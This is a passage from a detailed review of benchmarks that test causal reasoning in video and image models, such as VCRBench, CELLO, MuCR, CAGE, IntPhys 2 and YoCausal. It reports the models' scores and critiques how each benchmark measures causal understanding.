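People got 91.89% right, and Gemini got 23.14% without the video. GPT-5 located the evidence for about a quarter of its right answers and Gemini for about a seventh. Zhang and colleagues call the rest "spurious", which is too strong because, as they acknowledge, a model may notice the child bending down and still draw a poor box around her.

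The last column is better evidence of what holds models back. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a written account of the true evidence, after removing statements that gave away the answer. This closed about three fifths of the gap between Gemini and people. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the relevant events, although the account also identifies which events in a busy scene matter, and picking those out is itself a causal judgment. The remaining 16-point gap comes from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts, at least as the account described them.

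Counterfactual questions were the hardest type. Gemini got 34.54% of them right, compared with 56.83% of questions asking for an explanation.

Even when a model cites accurate evidence, it may not have used it. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran their test of cited boxes on NExT-QA as well as CLEVRER. On NExT-QA, the cited boxes agreed well with those of a separate object detector, but blacking them out changed 2.3% of the models' correct answers, compared with 2.1% for boxes of the same size elsewhere. The training examples cited each object in about two frames, while the objects were typically visible in 14 of the 16 frames. When the researchers hid the named objects in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers changed, compared with 5.5% for the matching control. The answers depended on the objects, but hardly at all on the moments that the models cited.

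### Putting shuffled steps in order

For *VCRBench*, Sarkar and Etemad (2025) cut each of 365 instructional videos into three to seven steps, shuffled the steps and asked models to restore the order, with no written options to choose from. To make lemonade, for example, someone has to cut the lemon before squeezing it and squeeze it before pouring the juice. An answer counts only if the whole order is right. Random guessing scores 7.8%, and people scored 96.4%.

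The table gives accuracy by number of steps. The figure in brackets is the accuracy per link that would produce the same score if a model had to get every link between neighbouring steps right and its chance of getting each one right were independent of the others. For example, a model that gets 81% of links right would order three steps (two links) correctly about 66% of the time (0.81²).

| Steps | Videos | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
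|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 126 | 40.5% (64%) | 60.3% (78%) | 64.8% (81%) |
| 4 | 105 | 37.1% (72%) | 50.5% (80%) | 66.7% (87%) |
| 5 | 80 | 16.2% (63%) | 36.2% (78%) | 46.2% (82%) |
| 6 | 30 | 6.7% (58%) | 43.3% (85%) | 53.3% (88%) |
| 7 | 24 | 4.2% (59%) | 20.8% (77%) | 29.2% (81%) |

The number of videos in each row can be calculated from the percentages. Accuracy falls sharply between four and five steps for all three models, and again at seven for the two Gemini models. But the Gemini models' accuracy per link stays between 77% and 88%, with no downward trend. Their lower scores on longer videos would be expected if every link were equally hard and longer videos simply had more links. Qwen's accuracy per link falls a little, although the last two rows contain only 54 videos in total.

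Most of the models picked the right description of a single step from three options about 80% of the time, but many of them still ordered the steps no better than chance. Recognising a step from a short list is much easier than describing it unaided, so the test may overstate how well the models understood the clips.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 54.2% when Sarkar and Etemad split the task in two, having the model describe each clip separately and then put the descriptions in order. In a version where the model described all the clips at once, showing it the video again during the ordering step lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 46.6%. Once the steps are in words, the model can order them from its general knowledge of how people make lemonade or paint shelves. VCRBench therefore tests whether a model can recognise steps and recall a familiar procedure, but it may not require the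 model to work out causes from the video itself.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores say little about what models can do in late 2026.

### Does the length of the chain make a question harder?

*DMC-CF* makes the most direct comparison on counterfactual questions by separating out 487 clips with few objects and chains of more than three causal steps. All five models scored four to seven points lower on these than on ordinary clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.87% instead of 81.03%, and GPT-5.2 got 64.72% instead of 70.52%. Most models lost less accuracy on clips with many objects but short chains.

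The gap is consistent, but the clips differ in more than chain length. A second intervention needs an intermediate result to act on, and longer chains have more of these, so long-chain clips probably produce more of the harder questions with two interventions. If the share of those questions were 17 percentage points higher for long chains, that would explain Gemini's gap by itself. Explaining GPT-5.2's gap would take a 29-point difference, so the mix of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

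In a newer task, models write the chain themselves. *From Cause to Effect* (Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev, 2026) gives a model a video and its first and last events, such as someone taking a selfie and a hiking stick hitting a groundhog, and the model has to supply the events in between. The chains average six to eight events. Each chain is scored by how well a separate language model, reading only that chain, can answer questions about what happened. The researchers kept only questions that this second model could answer from the true chain but not from the first and last events alone. They found that current models often leave out key events, invent events that never happened or write sequences that don't make causal sense. A single missing or invented event can spoil a short chain as well as a long one, so these failures don't show that length is the problem.

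To isolate the effect of chain length, a benchmark would have to ask about events at different distances from the same cause in the same clip, with yes and no equally likely to be the correct answer at every distance. CounterVQA and DMC-CF already have the graphs to do this, since they show how many arrows separate the event that a question changes from the event it asks about.

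## What do causal tests on still images show?

A photograph shows a single moment, so a model answering a causal question about it has to combine what is visible with what it already knows about how such scenes come about. If a photo shows a cup on its side with a ball resting against it, the ball probably knocked the cup over. But someone could have tipped the cup first and rolled the ball up to it later, and the photo would look the same. The photo also doesn't show how fast the ball was moving or how much it weighs, so nobody could work out what a slower ball would have done.

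Photos are better evidence for causes that are still acting, such as a shelf holding up books. In CELLO, Chen and colleagues say that one object causes another's current state if that state would not last without the first object. They acknowledge that deciding whether a person made a ball move takes different skills and may require video or a sequence of images. CCRV-Bench (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) has a more detailed rule. Its reviewers kept a causal link only if they could identify both objects, the visible evidence supported a physical mechanism running in one direction, and changing or removing the link should affect the second object. They dropped cases with several equally plausible mechanisms, which would rule out the fallen cup.

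### Questions about what holds things up

CELLO has 14,094 questions on photos from Visual Genome, a collection where people have labelled objects and the relations between them. Chen and colleagues matched those relations to small causal graphs, such as a chain or a common cause, and had ChatGPT write questions from them. The questions cover Pearl's three levels and a fourth, "discovery", which means finding what causes what.

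One photo in CELLO shows books on a shelf attached to a wall, with the question "Why are the books placed steadily?" The correct option mentions both the shelf and the wall. One wrong option mentions only the shelf, another is about sunlight from a window in the photo, and the third is about magnetic bookends that aren't in the photo. CELLO treats the wall as a confounder, meaning that it affects both the shelf and the books. But if the wall supports the books only by supporting the shelf, it is the first link in a causal chain. CELLO also classifies the question as intervention, although the question doesn't involve changing anything in the scene.

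The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent on 1,200 test questions. The last column is for a prompt that told the model to pick out the key objects, identify the causal graph, determine the type of task and recall the relevant ideas about causal inference.

| Level | Chance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the four-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 25 | 51 | 68 |
| Association | 25 | 43 | 50 |
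| Intervention | 33 | 50 | 64 |
| Counterfactual | 50 | 73 | 76 |
| All | 38 | 59 | 70 |

GPT-4o did best on counterfactuals, the highest of Pearl's levels. This is partly because all the counterfactual questions are yes/no, but it still did best there after a correction for chance. Many of these questions can be answered without the photo. For example, anyone would answer no to "If the shelf has fallen down, would the books still be placed steadily?" The main results include chance scores but no blind baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 73% depends on seeing the picture.

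Chen and colleagues also turned the questions into unsuitable requests, such as asking the model to bring over a shelf full of books. The right answer was always no, so this test mostly measured how readily a model agrees to a request. Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 49% to 4%, and BakLlava's from 57% to 3%. GPT-4o's accuracy held steady, but only because it typically replied that it was a language model and couldn't interact with the physical world.

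Gao and colleagues tested much newer models on similar scenes with CCRV-Bench, a set of 800 questions that GPT-5.1 wrote about 100 Visual Genome photos. Each answer gets a third of a point for identifying the right objects, a third for the right mechanism and a third for the right conclusion, but a later part counts only if the earlier ones are correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 89.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 89.3%, so plain questions of this kind are now fairly easy for strong models.

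Scores dropped when Gao and colleagues added a constraint to each question. They replaced object names with symbols such as "Node_A", asked for the coordinates of an object, inserted a false statement about the photo, or limited the length of the answer. GPT-5.5 lost 10.4 points on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 29.7. Gao and colleagues conclude that high scores on plain questions don't establish reliable causal reasoning. That is a fair warning, but the drop also reflects other skills. Asking for coordinates lowered scores the most on average, and it tests locating objects as much as reasoning. Across all 14 models, the share of answers that identified the right objects fell from 85.7% to 71.3%, and an answer that identifies the wrong objects gets no credit for a correct conclusion. The false statements, however, raised the causal score of every model, possibly because they drew attention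 to the relevant link.

### Matching a cause to its effect

MuCR tests whether a model can connect a picture of a cause with a picture of its effect. In *Multimodal Causal Reasoning Benchmark*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had volunteers write 4,000 pairs of captions, each describing a cause and its effect. Image generators turned the captions into pictures, and volunteers picked the best ones, which gave 12,000 pairs in three styles. The model sees the cause and chooses the effect from four pictures. It also chooses the phrase and the sentence that best explain the connection.

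MuCR presents each case in both pictures and text, so it can separate the difficulty of the reasoning from the difficulty of interpreting the pictures. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, chose the right effect 94% of the time from text and 87% from pictures. Its score on explanations was 93% with text and 78% with pictures. People did about as well with pictures as with text.

Most of the gap probably comes from perception. Adding written descriptions of the pictures raised o1's score on choosing the effect from 87.5% to 91.25%, and Claude 3's from 58% to 73%. Changing only the format in which the pictures were presented raised Gemini 1.5's score from 66.5% to 83.5%.

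The task may also require less causal knowledge than it seems to. The volunteers wrote captions in groups of four, with similar causes and effects but different details. In one group, a man, a woman and an old man all drive too fast, and the police stop them or give them a ticket. If the four effect pictures come from the same group, a model can choose the right one by matching the driver, even if it hasn't learned that speeding leads to tickets.

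### Adding "if" to a question about a photo

Some earlier benchmarks took ordinary questions about photos and added a hypothetical condition. *What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues) did this for 2,217 questions from VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photos. One photo shows two cats, one of them on a television screen, so the answer to "How many cats are in the image?" changes from two to one if the TV is off.

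Every model but one did worse in all three groups of questions when the questions included a supposition. The larger version of InstructBLIP fell from 60.2% to 31.6% on counting questions like the one about the cats, and from 84.6% to 68.8% on yes/no questions. The right answer to 65.7% of the yes/no questions with suppositions is no, so a model that always said no would have beaten seven of the eight models tested on them. Many of the suppositions were designed to reverse the original answer, so a model that ignored them would often be wrong.

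Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence of this in *Eyes Can Deceive*. Their benchmark, CFMM, has 1,200 photos, each with one plain question and four that include a supposition. Every question has two options. Seven open models got 71% to 83% of the plain questions right but 57% to 64% of the others. On counting, LLaVA got 87% of the plain questions right and 51% of the others. It got both kinds right 42% of the time, close to the 44% expected if its successes on the two were unrelated. Seeing the scene correctly therefore didn't help it answer the others, which fits the researchers' view that models tend to answer from what the image shows and overlook the supposition.

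These questions rarely involve much causal reasoning. For example, "How many plates would there be if two more were added?" requires only counting and addition. The models tested are also old. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) introduced 3,049 examples that test whether a model can follow instructions to answer from either a counterfactual context or general knowledge, and it uses paired accuracy. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) has 1,003 questions about imagined changes to objects in real photos, with up to 24 options each, but it tests spatial reasoning.

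### Which way does the cause run?

Weng, Li and colleagues designed two benchmarks to test causal direction by itself, because they found that existing questions often didn't require causal reasoning. They checked 100 causal questions from VCR, a benchmark of film stills, and found that a model could answer 46% of them just by recognising objects and activities. One question asks why a person is holding on to a rope. One option mentions train tracks, which aren't in the picture, and two others describe things the person isn't doing. That leaves only the correct answer, that the person is trying not to be washed away. Because the sample was small, the true share could be about ten points higher or lower.

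*What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026) pairs each photo with two captions that differ only in the direction of cause and effect. For a photo of a woman with an umbrella, one caption gives the rain as the reason she is holding it, and the other gives her holding it as the reason for the rain. The captions come from "why" questions in two older datasets, which supplied 1,947 photos for VQA-Causal and 3,511 for VCR-Causal. Each photo's pair is written in 12 different wordings, using phrases such as "is due to" and "leads to".

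On VQA-Causal, ten of the twelve models in the main comparison scored at most 52%, where guessing gives 50%. People got about 99% on VQA-Causal and 98% on VCR-Causal. Most of the models were CLIP-type models, which rate how well a caption matches a picture and don't write answers. LLaVA 1.6, which writes answers, did best with 58.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model tested, got 42.0% on VQA-Causal and 43.7% on VCR-Causal. Guessing would almost never produce scores that low on so many photos, so either the model tended to favour the wrong caption or the scoring method put it at a disadvantage. There seem to be no published scores on these two benchmarks for the large commercial models.

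Weng and colleagues then gave the CLIP-type models separate captions about the objects and activities in the same photos. The models got between 72% and 96% right, so they could recognise what was in the pictures. Weng and colleagues conclude that the models fail at causal reasoning, but a model that was barely sensitive to word order would show the same pattern. The wrong captions in this control test contain different words, such as "sunny" instead of "raining", while the two causal captions contain nearly the same words in a different order.

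The scores for individual wordings support this explanation. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to distinguish word order. The table gives its average accuracy on VQA-Causal over the two kinds of wording, before and after Weng and colleagues fine-tuned it on captions with the right and wrong causal direction.

| Wording | Example | NegCLIP | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect first (7 wordings) | "is caused by" | 64.8% | 68.0% |
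| Cause first (5 wordings) | "leads to" | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| All 12 | | 50.9% | 61.5% |

Although NegCLIP scored close to 50% overall, it chose the caption that mentioned the effect first about two thirds of the time, whichever wording linked the two events. It apparently responded to the order of the events but not to the meaning of the linking words. Further training mostly removed this preference. Accuracy on cause-first wordings rose to about chance, while accuracy on effect-first wordings rose by only three points. On VCR-Causal, whose photos came from a different source than the training examples, the overall score rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

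Weng and colleagues attribute the models' failures to a lack of causal language in the training data. Only 0.08% of about 5.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M, a large collection of images with captions, contained causal expressions such as "because" or "lead to". In COCO, a smaller collection, the figure was 0.01%. This explanation is plausible for CLIP-type models, which learn mostly from captions, although 0.08% of 400 million is still more than 300,000 captions. It can't easily explain the failures of LLaVA and Qwen, which are built around language models that were trained on a great deal of causal language. A proper test would require training the same model on data with more and fewer causal captions.

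The photos may not matter much either. Umbrellas don't cause rain in any photo, so a person could pick the right caption without looking. To check, Weng and colleagues tested Vicuna, a language model that takes only text. It got 50.9% on VQA-Causal and 56.0% on VCR-Causal, which they took as evidence that text alone isn't enough. But Vicuna is a small model from 2023, and on VCR-Causal it beat all but one of the models that were given the photos. A strong language model would probably do much better without the images, so a high score from a newer multimodal model wouldn't show that it had inferred the cause from the photo.

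### Do models lack ability or guidance?

Two papers from 2026 give nearly opposite explanations for models' weakness on still images. Hoang and Hasan argue that many models can write fluent explanations without being able to represent the causes behind them. In *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*, Pratama, Han and Ding argue that models mostly lack guidance about which details matter.

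Hoang and Hasan's benchmark, CAGE, has 49,500 questions about 5,500 photos. One photo shows a beach, and the question is what would happen to the umbrellas if a strong wind blew from the mountains. In one test, a model simply answers in words. In another, it first has to write a causal chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple", and then answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the answers and the chains from 0 to 10. The "abstraction gap" is the difference between the average scores for answers and chains, divided by the score for answers:

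gap = (answer − chain) / answer.

A gap of 0 means the chains are as good as the answers, and a gap near 1 means the model produces almost no usable chains. Seven of the eight open models in the main test had gaps of at least 0.5. The table gives each model's scores on counterfactual questions, its average gap, and its gap when it wrote the answer before the chain.

| Model | Answer score | Chain score | Average gap | Gap with the answer first |
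|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7.99 | 4.28 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 2.05 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.06 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Many of the low chain scores came from models that didn't write a chain. CogVLM2 gave only a written answer 81% of the time and nothing 17% of the time. LLaVA-RLHF left 76% of its responses blank. These models may have been unable to work out the causes, or they may have been bad at following an unfamiliar format. Writing the answer first shrank the gap for all four models in the table and removed most of it for Qwen-VL-Chat. If Qwen-VL-Chat had lacked the causal structure, changing the order shouldn't have helped so much.

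Hoang and Hasan tried to rule out the format explanation by asking for lists separated by commas instead of arrows. The gap grew for MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 and shrank a little for Qwen-VL-Chat, so the arrows were probably not the problem. But the models still had to follow a list format, and Hoang and Hasan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations. A better check would use another program to extract the chain from each written answer. If the extracted chains were good, that would mean the model had identified the causes correctly and failed only to write them in the requested format.

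Hoang and Hasan also trained five models on 45,000 examples, including causal chains for the questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Qwen-VL-Chat's chain score on counterfactual questions rose from 4.28 to 6.47, but MiniGPT-4's fell from 2.05 to 0.54. They conclude that training can bring out an ability a model already has but can't create one. However, MiniGPT-4 scored almost the same (0.53) after training on the same examples without the chains. Training usually teaches a model at least the format of its examples, so MiniGPT-4's low scores may reflect this training run more than what the model could learn.

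The gap also varies among multimodal models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.46 for chains and 8.60 for answers, and Qwen3-VL had a moderate gap of 0.31. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-RLHF share a basic architecture but have gaps of 0.03 and 0.84. Hoang and Hasan suspect that LLaVA-RLHF's extra training for answer accuracy also made it less likely to write chains.

Pratama and colleagues took existing questions about photos and built a graph for each one, containing only the objects, attributes, relations and assumptions needed for the answer. The graph for "Have these people just married?" includes the wedding dress, the suit, the cake and the assumption that a decorated cake suggests a wedding. Their benchmark, ViLCaR, scores whether a model identifies the relevant details, reasons consistently and answers correctly.

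They tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no examples, with ordinary examples and with causal graphs in the prompt.

| Score (0 to 1) | No examples | Ordinary examples | Causal graphs, best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant details | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Consistent reasoning | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.690 |
| Right answers | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.768 |

Pratama and colleagues conclude that the model is limited more by a lack of guidance than by an inability to reason. The gains are too small to support that. The test set has about 1,250 questions, and the model answered about six more of them correctly. The other two scores compare the model's reasoning with the official graph, so including graphs in the prompt could raise them just by teaching the model to use similar words.

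The design of the graphs makes the small gain in correct answers even harder to explain. Pratama and colleagues cut each graph down to what a language model needed to answer the question without the image. If Qwen had received the graph for the question it was answering, it should have got nearly all the answers right, but it got 23% wrong. The prompt may instead have contained graphs for other questions, as the term "few-shot" suggests, in which case the experiment didn't test whether guidance on the question itself would help. If Qwen did receive the graph for each question, its errors count against the conclusion.

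CELLO's four-step prompt is better evidence for the guidance explanation because it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 points without revealing any answers. But the largest gains were on discovery and intervention questions, and some of those gains may have come from explaining terms, such as "confounder", that the model needed to understand the task.

Neither paper shows how much a model's causal reasoning depends on the photo. The chain about the wind and the umbrellas follows almost entirely from the question, and anyone who knows what beach umbrellas are could write it without seeing the photo. Another CAGE question asks how the same scene would differ on a holiday weekend, and its official chain runs from the holiday to more visitors to a crowded beach. Gemini 2.5 Flash's good chains show that it can write a simple causal sequence, but finding out whether it got any of that sequence from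 the photo would require a blind baseline, in which the model answers without the photo.

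## How can causal understanding be tested without worded answers?

The benchmarks so far use words in the question, the answer or both, so a model can fail by misreading a question or succeed because the wording gives the answer away. Developmental psychologists devised a method called violation of expectation for infants, who can't answer questions. They show an infant two events that match except that one is physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that the infants expected the ball to be there.

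Infants may also look longer at a scene just because it is more eye-catching. According to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), experimenters reduce this problem by first letting infants get used to similar scenes. Tests on models have a similar problem, because a video can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to physics.

### How researchers measure a model's surprise

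For a model that predicts video, researchers use the prediction error as the measure of surprise. One example is V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta that predict a numerical summary of the missing part of a video, called a representation, instead of its pixels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the video into overlapping windows, typically of 16 to 32 frames.
2. Give the model the first part of a window and have it predict the representation of the rest.
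3. Compute the representation of the frames that actually followed, and measure its distance from the prediction.
4. Average these distances over all the windows.

The model gets a pair right if its average error is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, even if the errors are 0.51 and 0.50. A harder version of the test compares each video's error with a fixed threshold, so the model can wrongly class a possible but complicated video as impossible.

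Many video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from video. To measure such a model's surprise at a real clip, researchers add known noise to the clip and have the model estimate that noise. The average squared difference between the estimate and the true noise is the denoising loss. A higher loss roughly means the model gives the clip a lower probability. The model doesn't have to generate any video.

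Models that answer in text usually get a direct question instead, such as whether the events in a video are physically possible. This test uses words, but the question is the same for every video, so its wording can't give away the answer.

### IntPhys 2: four videos for every scene

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built 1,416 simulated videos of about ten seconds each around four principles:

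- **Permanence:** objects continue to exist when they are out of sight.
- **Immutability:** objects keep their shape and structure.
- **Spatio-temporal continuity:** objects move smoothly through space and time.
- **Solidity:** objects can't pass through one another.

Every scene hides objects for a while, either behind something or because the camera turns away, so a model has to remember what was there. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it.

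| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

A model whose error is always higher when the ball changes course gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column shows results for the original IntPhys, which has simpler scenes. The held-out videos resemble the hardest part of the main set, and Meta keeps their answers private.

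| Model | How tested | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Prediction error | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Prediction error | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos-4B | Prediction error | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Question | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| GPT-4o | Question | – | 53.75 | 53.19 |
| People | Rating | – | 96.44 | 92.44 |

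The models' main-set scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They ran the models on the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.40% there, or 97 of 172 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. People had a harder task than the models scored by prediction error, because people rated single videos while those models' scores come from pairs.

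Bordes and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA's fall from 98% to about 54% has to do with memory, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2. But IntPhys 2 also has more realistic scenes and a camera that often moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate memory.

Newer open models that answer in text have done no better. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on the main set, including Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, and all scored between 48% and 50%. One of the four, LLaVA-OneVision-2, labelled most events plausible whatever the video showed. *PhyDetEx* (2025), a study of generated videos, found an extreme form of the same bias in MiniCPM-V 4.5, which recognised 97.6% of the plausible videos but only 10.4% of the implausible ones. Its average of 54% is close to chance because it gave nearly every video the same answer.

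### YoCausal: real videos played backwards

Creating impossible events usually requires a simulator, but *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates unusual events by reversing real footage. It uses 1,232 clips of three to five seconds from existing collections of everyday events, physics demonstrations, human actions and animal behaviour. For each of 13 open video generators, it compares the denoising loss on the original and reversed clips, with the same noise added to both.

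Their Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the share of clips for which reversal raises the loss:

RSI = (clips where reversed loss > forward loss) / (all clips).

Xie and colleagues calculate the score separately for each of the four collections and average the results. A model insensitive to the direction of time should score about 50%.

A high RSI doesn't show that a model has learned anything about causes. A car driving backwards along a highway is unusual simply because cars normally drive forwards. A vase that reassembles itself and pushes a hammer away is unusual for that kind of reason too, but its effect also comes before its cause. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) is meant to isolate this extra oddity:

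CCI = RSI(causal clips) − RSI(non-causal clips).

The method follows an experiment in which infants reacted more strongly to a reversed causal event than to a reversed non-causal one. Gemini 3.0 Pro sorted the clips by whether one event visibly caused another. Subtracting the response to reversed non-causal clips from the response to reversed causal clips isolates the response to reversed causes, if time's direction affects both groups equally.

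The table shows results for five of the models and for the people who judged the same clips. All figures are percentages except CCI, which is in percentage points.

| | RSI, all clips | RSI, causal | RSI, non-causal | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.86 | 57.95 | 58.15 | −0.20 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.19 | 55.73 | 50.22 | 5.51 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.24 | 54.80 | 48.89 | 5.91 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.05 | 51.15 | 51.44 | −0.29 |
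| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 41.18 | 38.93 | 44.00 | −5.07 |
| People | 79.08 | 85.09 | 76.42 | 8.67 |

The first column can fall outside the range of the next two because the mix of causal and non-causal clips differs between the collections.

LTX-Video-2B had the highest RSI of any model but a CCI of about zero. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model can detect time's direction without understanding causes. They also interpret the Wan models' positive CCI scores as early signs of causal understanding, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the causal and non-causal groups are about equal in size, chance alone could produce a CCI of five or six points in either direction, so Wan2.1-14B's 5.91 is at the edge of what the test can detect.

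The RSI also seems to reflect something other than the direction of time. HunyuanVideo scored 86.50% on human actions, above the human score of 76.0%, but only 25.80% on everyday events. This means it had a lower loss on the reversed version of about 371 of the 500 everyday clips, far more than chance would produce. Xie and colleagues suggest that models scoring below 50% have learned local smoothness but not the direction of time. This explanation fits a score near 50% better than it fits a strong preference for reversed video.

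Both versions of a clip came with the original's caption, so a mismatch with the caption could have raised the loss on the reversed version. Removing the captions for three models ruled out this explanation, since RSI changed by less than three points and every CCI kept its sign.

The subtraction may not isolate causes. Xie and colleagues found nearly the same amount of motion in the causal and non-causal clips, but the same amount of motion can look very different in reverse. Glass fragments fly apart and don't reassemble, and a model could learn this without learning that the hammer broke the vase.

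Reversing a clip can also produce a physically possible causal event. When ball A hits a stationary ball B of the same weight, as with ComPhy's light balls, A stops and B rolls off. In reverse, B rolls in, hits A and stops, and A rolls off. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with such symmetrical events. They call the reversed clips natural counterfactuals, but these aren't counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, which would change one thing and keep the rest the same.

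The models' ranking on the test agreed fairly well with people's judgments of which generated videos showed more plausible causes (rank correlation 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the ranking correlated almost as strongly with the models' number of parameters (0.66), so larger models may do better on both measures.

### Remembering a contact that the clip left out

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept a worded instruction but replaced the written answer options with pictures. In one task, a model watches a video and picks the frames that come just before or after a named action. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73.87% right with written options and 30.00% with frames, where guessing gives 25%. Picking the right frames is hard for people too, who got only 44% on a sample of these questions.

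A second task shows the start of a simulated block tower's fall and four possible continuations. Gemini got 69.62% right, and people got 80%. The wrong options are reversed or scrambled frames, so a model can rule them out by checking which sequence runs smoothly, without predicting how the tower will fall.

The third task comes from research on human memory. In the original experiment, adults watched videos of someone launching an object, such as kicking a ball, with the moment of contact cut out. If the next footage showed the ball in flight, they often reported having seen the kick, because their memory had filled in the cause that the footage implied. They did not if unrelated footage followed or the segments were scrambled.

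In a later study, *Filling the gap despite full attention*, a blank white screen after the gap had about the same effect as unrelated footage. People therefore seem to infer the contact from what follows the gap, instead of predicting it as the gap begins. Another study, *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, found the effect equally in familiar and unfamiliar contexts, so it doesn't depend on knowing a particular kind of event, such as a soccer kick.

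Chakraborty and colleagues made 20 similar videos from recordings of everyday actions, such as taking off a shoe. Each has a complete version and one that leaves out the moment of contact, and each version continues with the real aftermath, with unrelated footage or in scrambled order. The model sees a video and then the contact frame, and has to say whether that frame was in the video.

| | Said yes when the frame was there | Said yes when it was missing | Accuracy |
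|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 67% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 37% | 60% |

Gemini said much more often than Qwen that a missing frame had been shown, but it also said yes more often when the frame was there. Both models score 0.51 on a standard measure of how well they tell the two cases apart, which corrects for a bias towards yes and gives 0 for guessing. Gemini's false memories therefore reflect a tendency to say yes at least as much as any inference about causes.

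Accuracy is a poor measure of causal understanding on this task. A model that stored every frame perfectly would score 100% without inferring anything, while people make mistakes because they infer the cause. A better test is whether a model reports the missing contact more often when the aftermath implies it. Over three runs, Gemini showed this pattern only partly, and Qwen showed the opposite. Chakraborty and colleagues used ten incomplete videos per condition and do not claim that these differences are statistically significant.

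### Does low surprise at physical events amount to causal understanding?

The best evidence that video models gain some physical understanding is V-JEPA's score of 98.30% on the original IntPhys. That benchmark uses sets of four matched videos, so a preference for one kind of motion can't explain the score. V-JEPA learned from natural video and was not trained on the test, so it must have picked up some regularities in how objects behave, at least in simple scenes.

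*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a smaller model that predicts the results of actions in simple simulated tasks. Its error rose when an object jumped to a random place. In *Two Actions from One State* (2026), another such model, Fork-JEPA, responded more strongly to such jumps than to a change of colour. On one task the ratio was 7.5, compared with 1.3 for LeWorldModel. A model that responded only to visible change would not be expected to separate the two so clearly.

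The strongest evidence against using prediction error to test causal understanding comes from Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and had it either stop at that height or keep falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher in both settings when the ball stopped, even though a solid platform should stop it.

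| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Higher error for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | The possible event |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible | The impossible event |

A test that used only the gap would have suggested that the model understood that objects need support. Hristov and colleagues also set a single threshold for calling an event impossible, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that landed on the platform. In other videos, a version of V-JEPA 2 usually had a higher error on a single repeated frame than on the real motion, and shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered its error.

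A higher error may also come from a part of the picture unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared a model's error there with its error over all the predicted video. For one small V-JEPA model, the two measures led to different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model was correct only when error was measured over all the predicted video, and in the other 24 only when it was measured at the violation. Measuring only at the violation is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't always lower the score.

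Even a perfect score would mostly measure prediction, the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. A model could predict every recording correctly and still be wrong about the cause, as in the example of the hidden string that tips the cup. IntPhys 2 comes closer to testing causes because its videos show the same scene with and without the brick.

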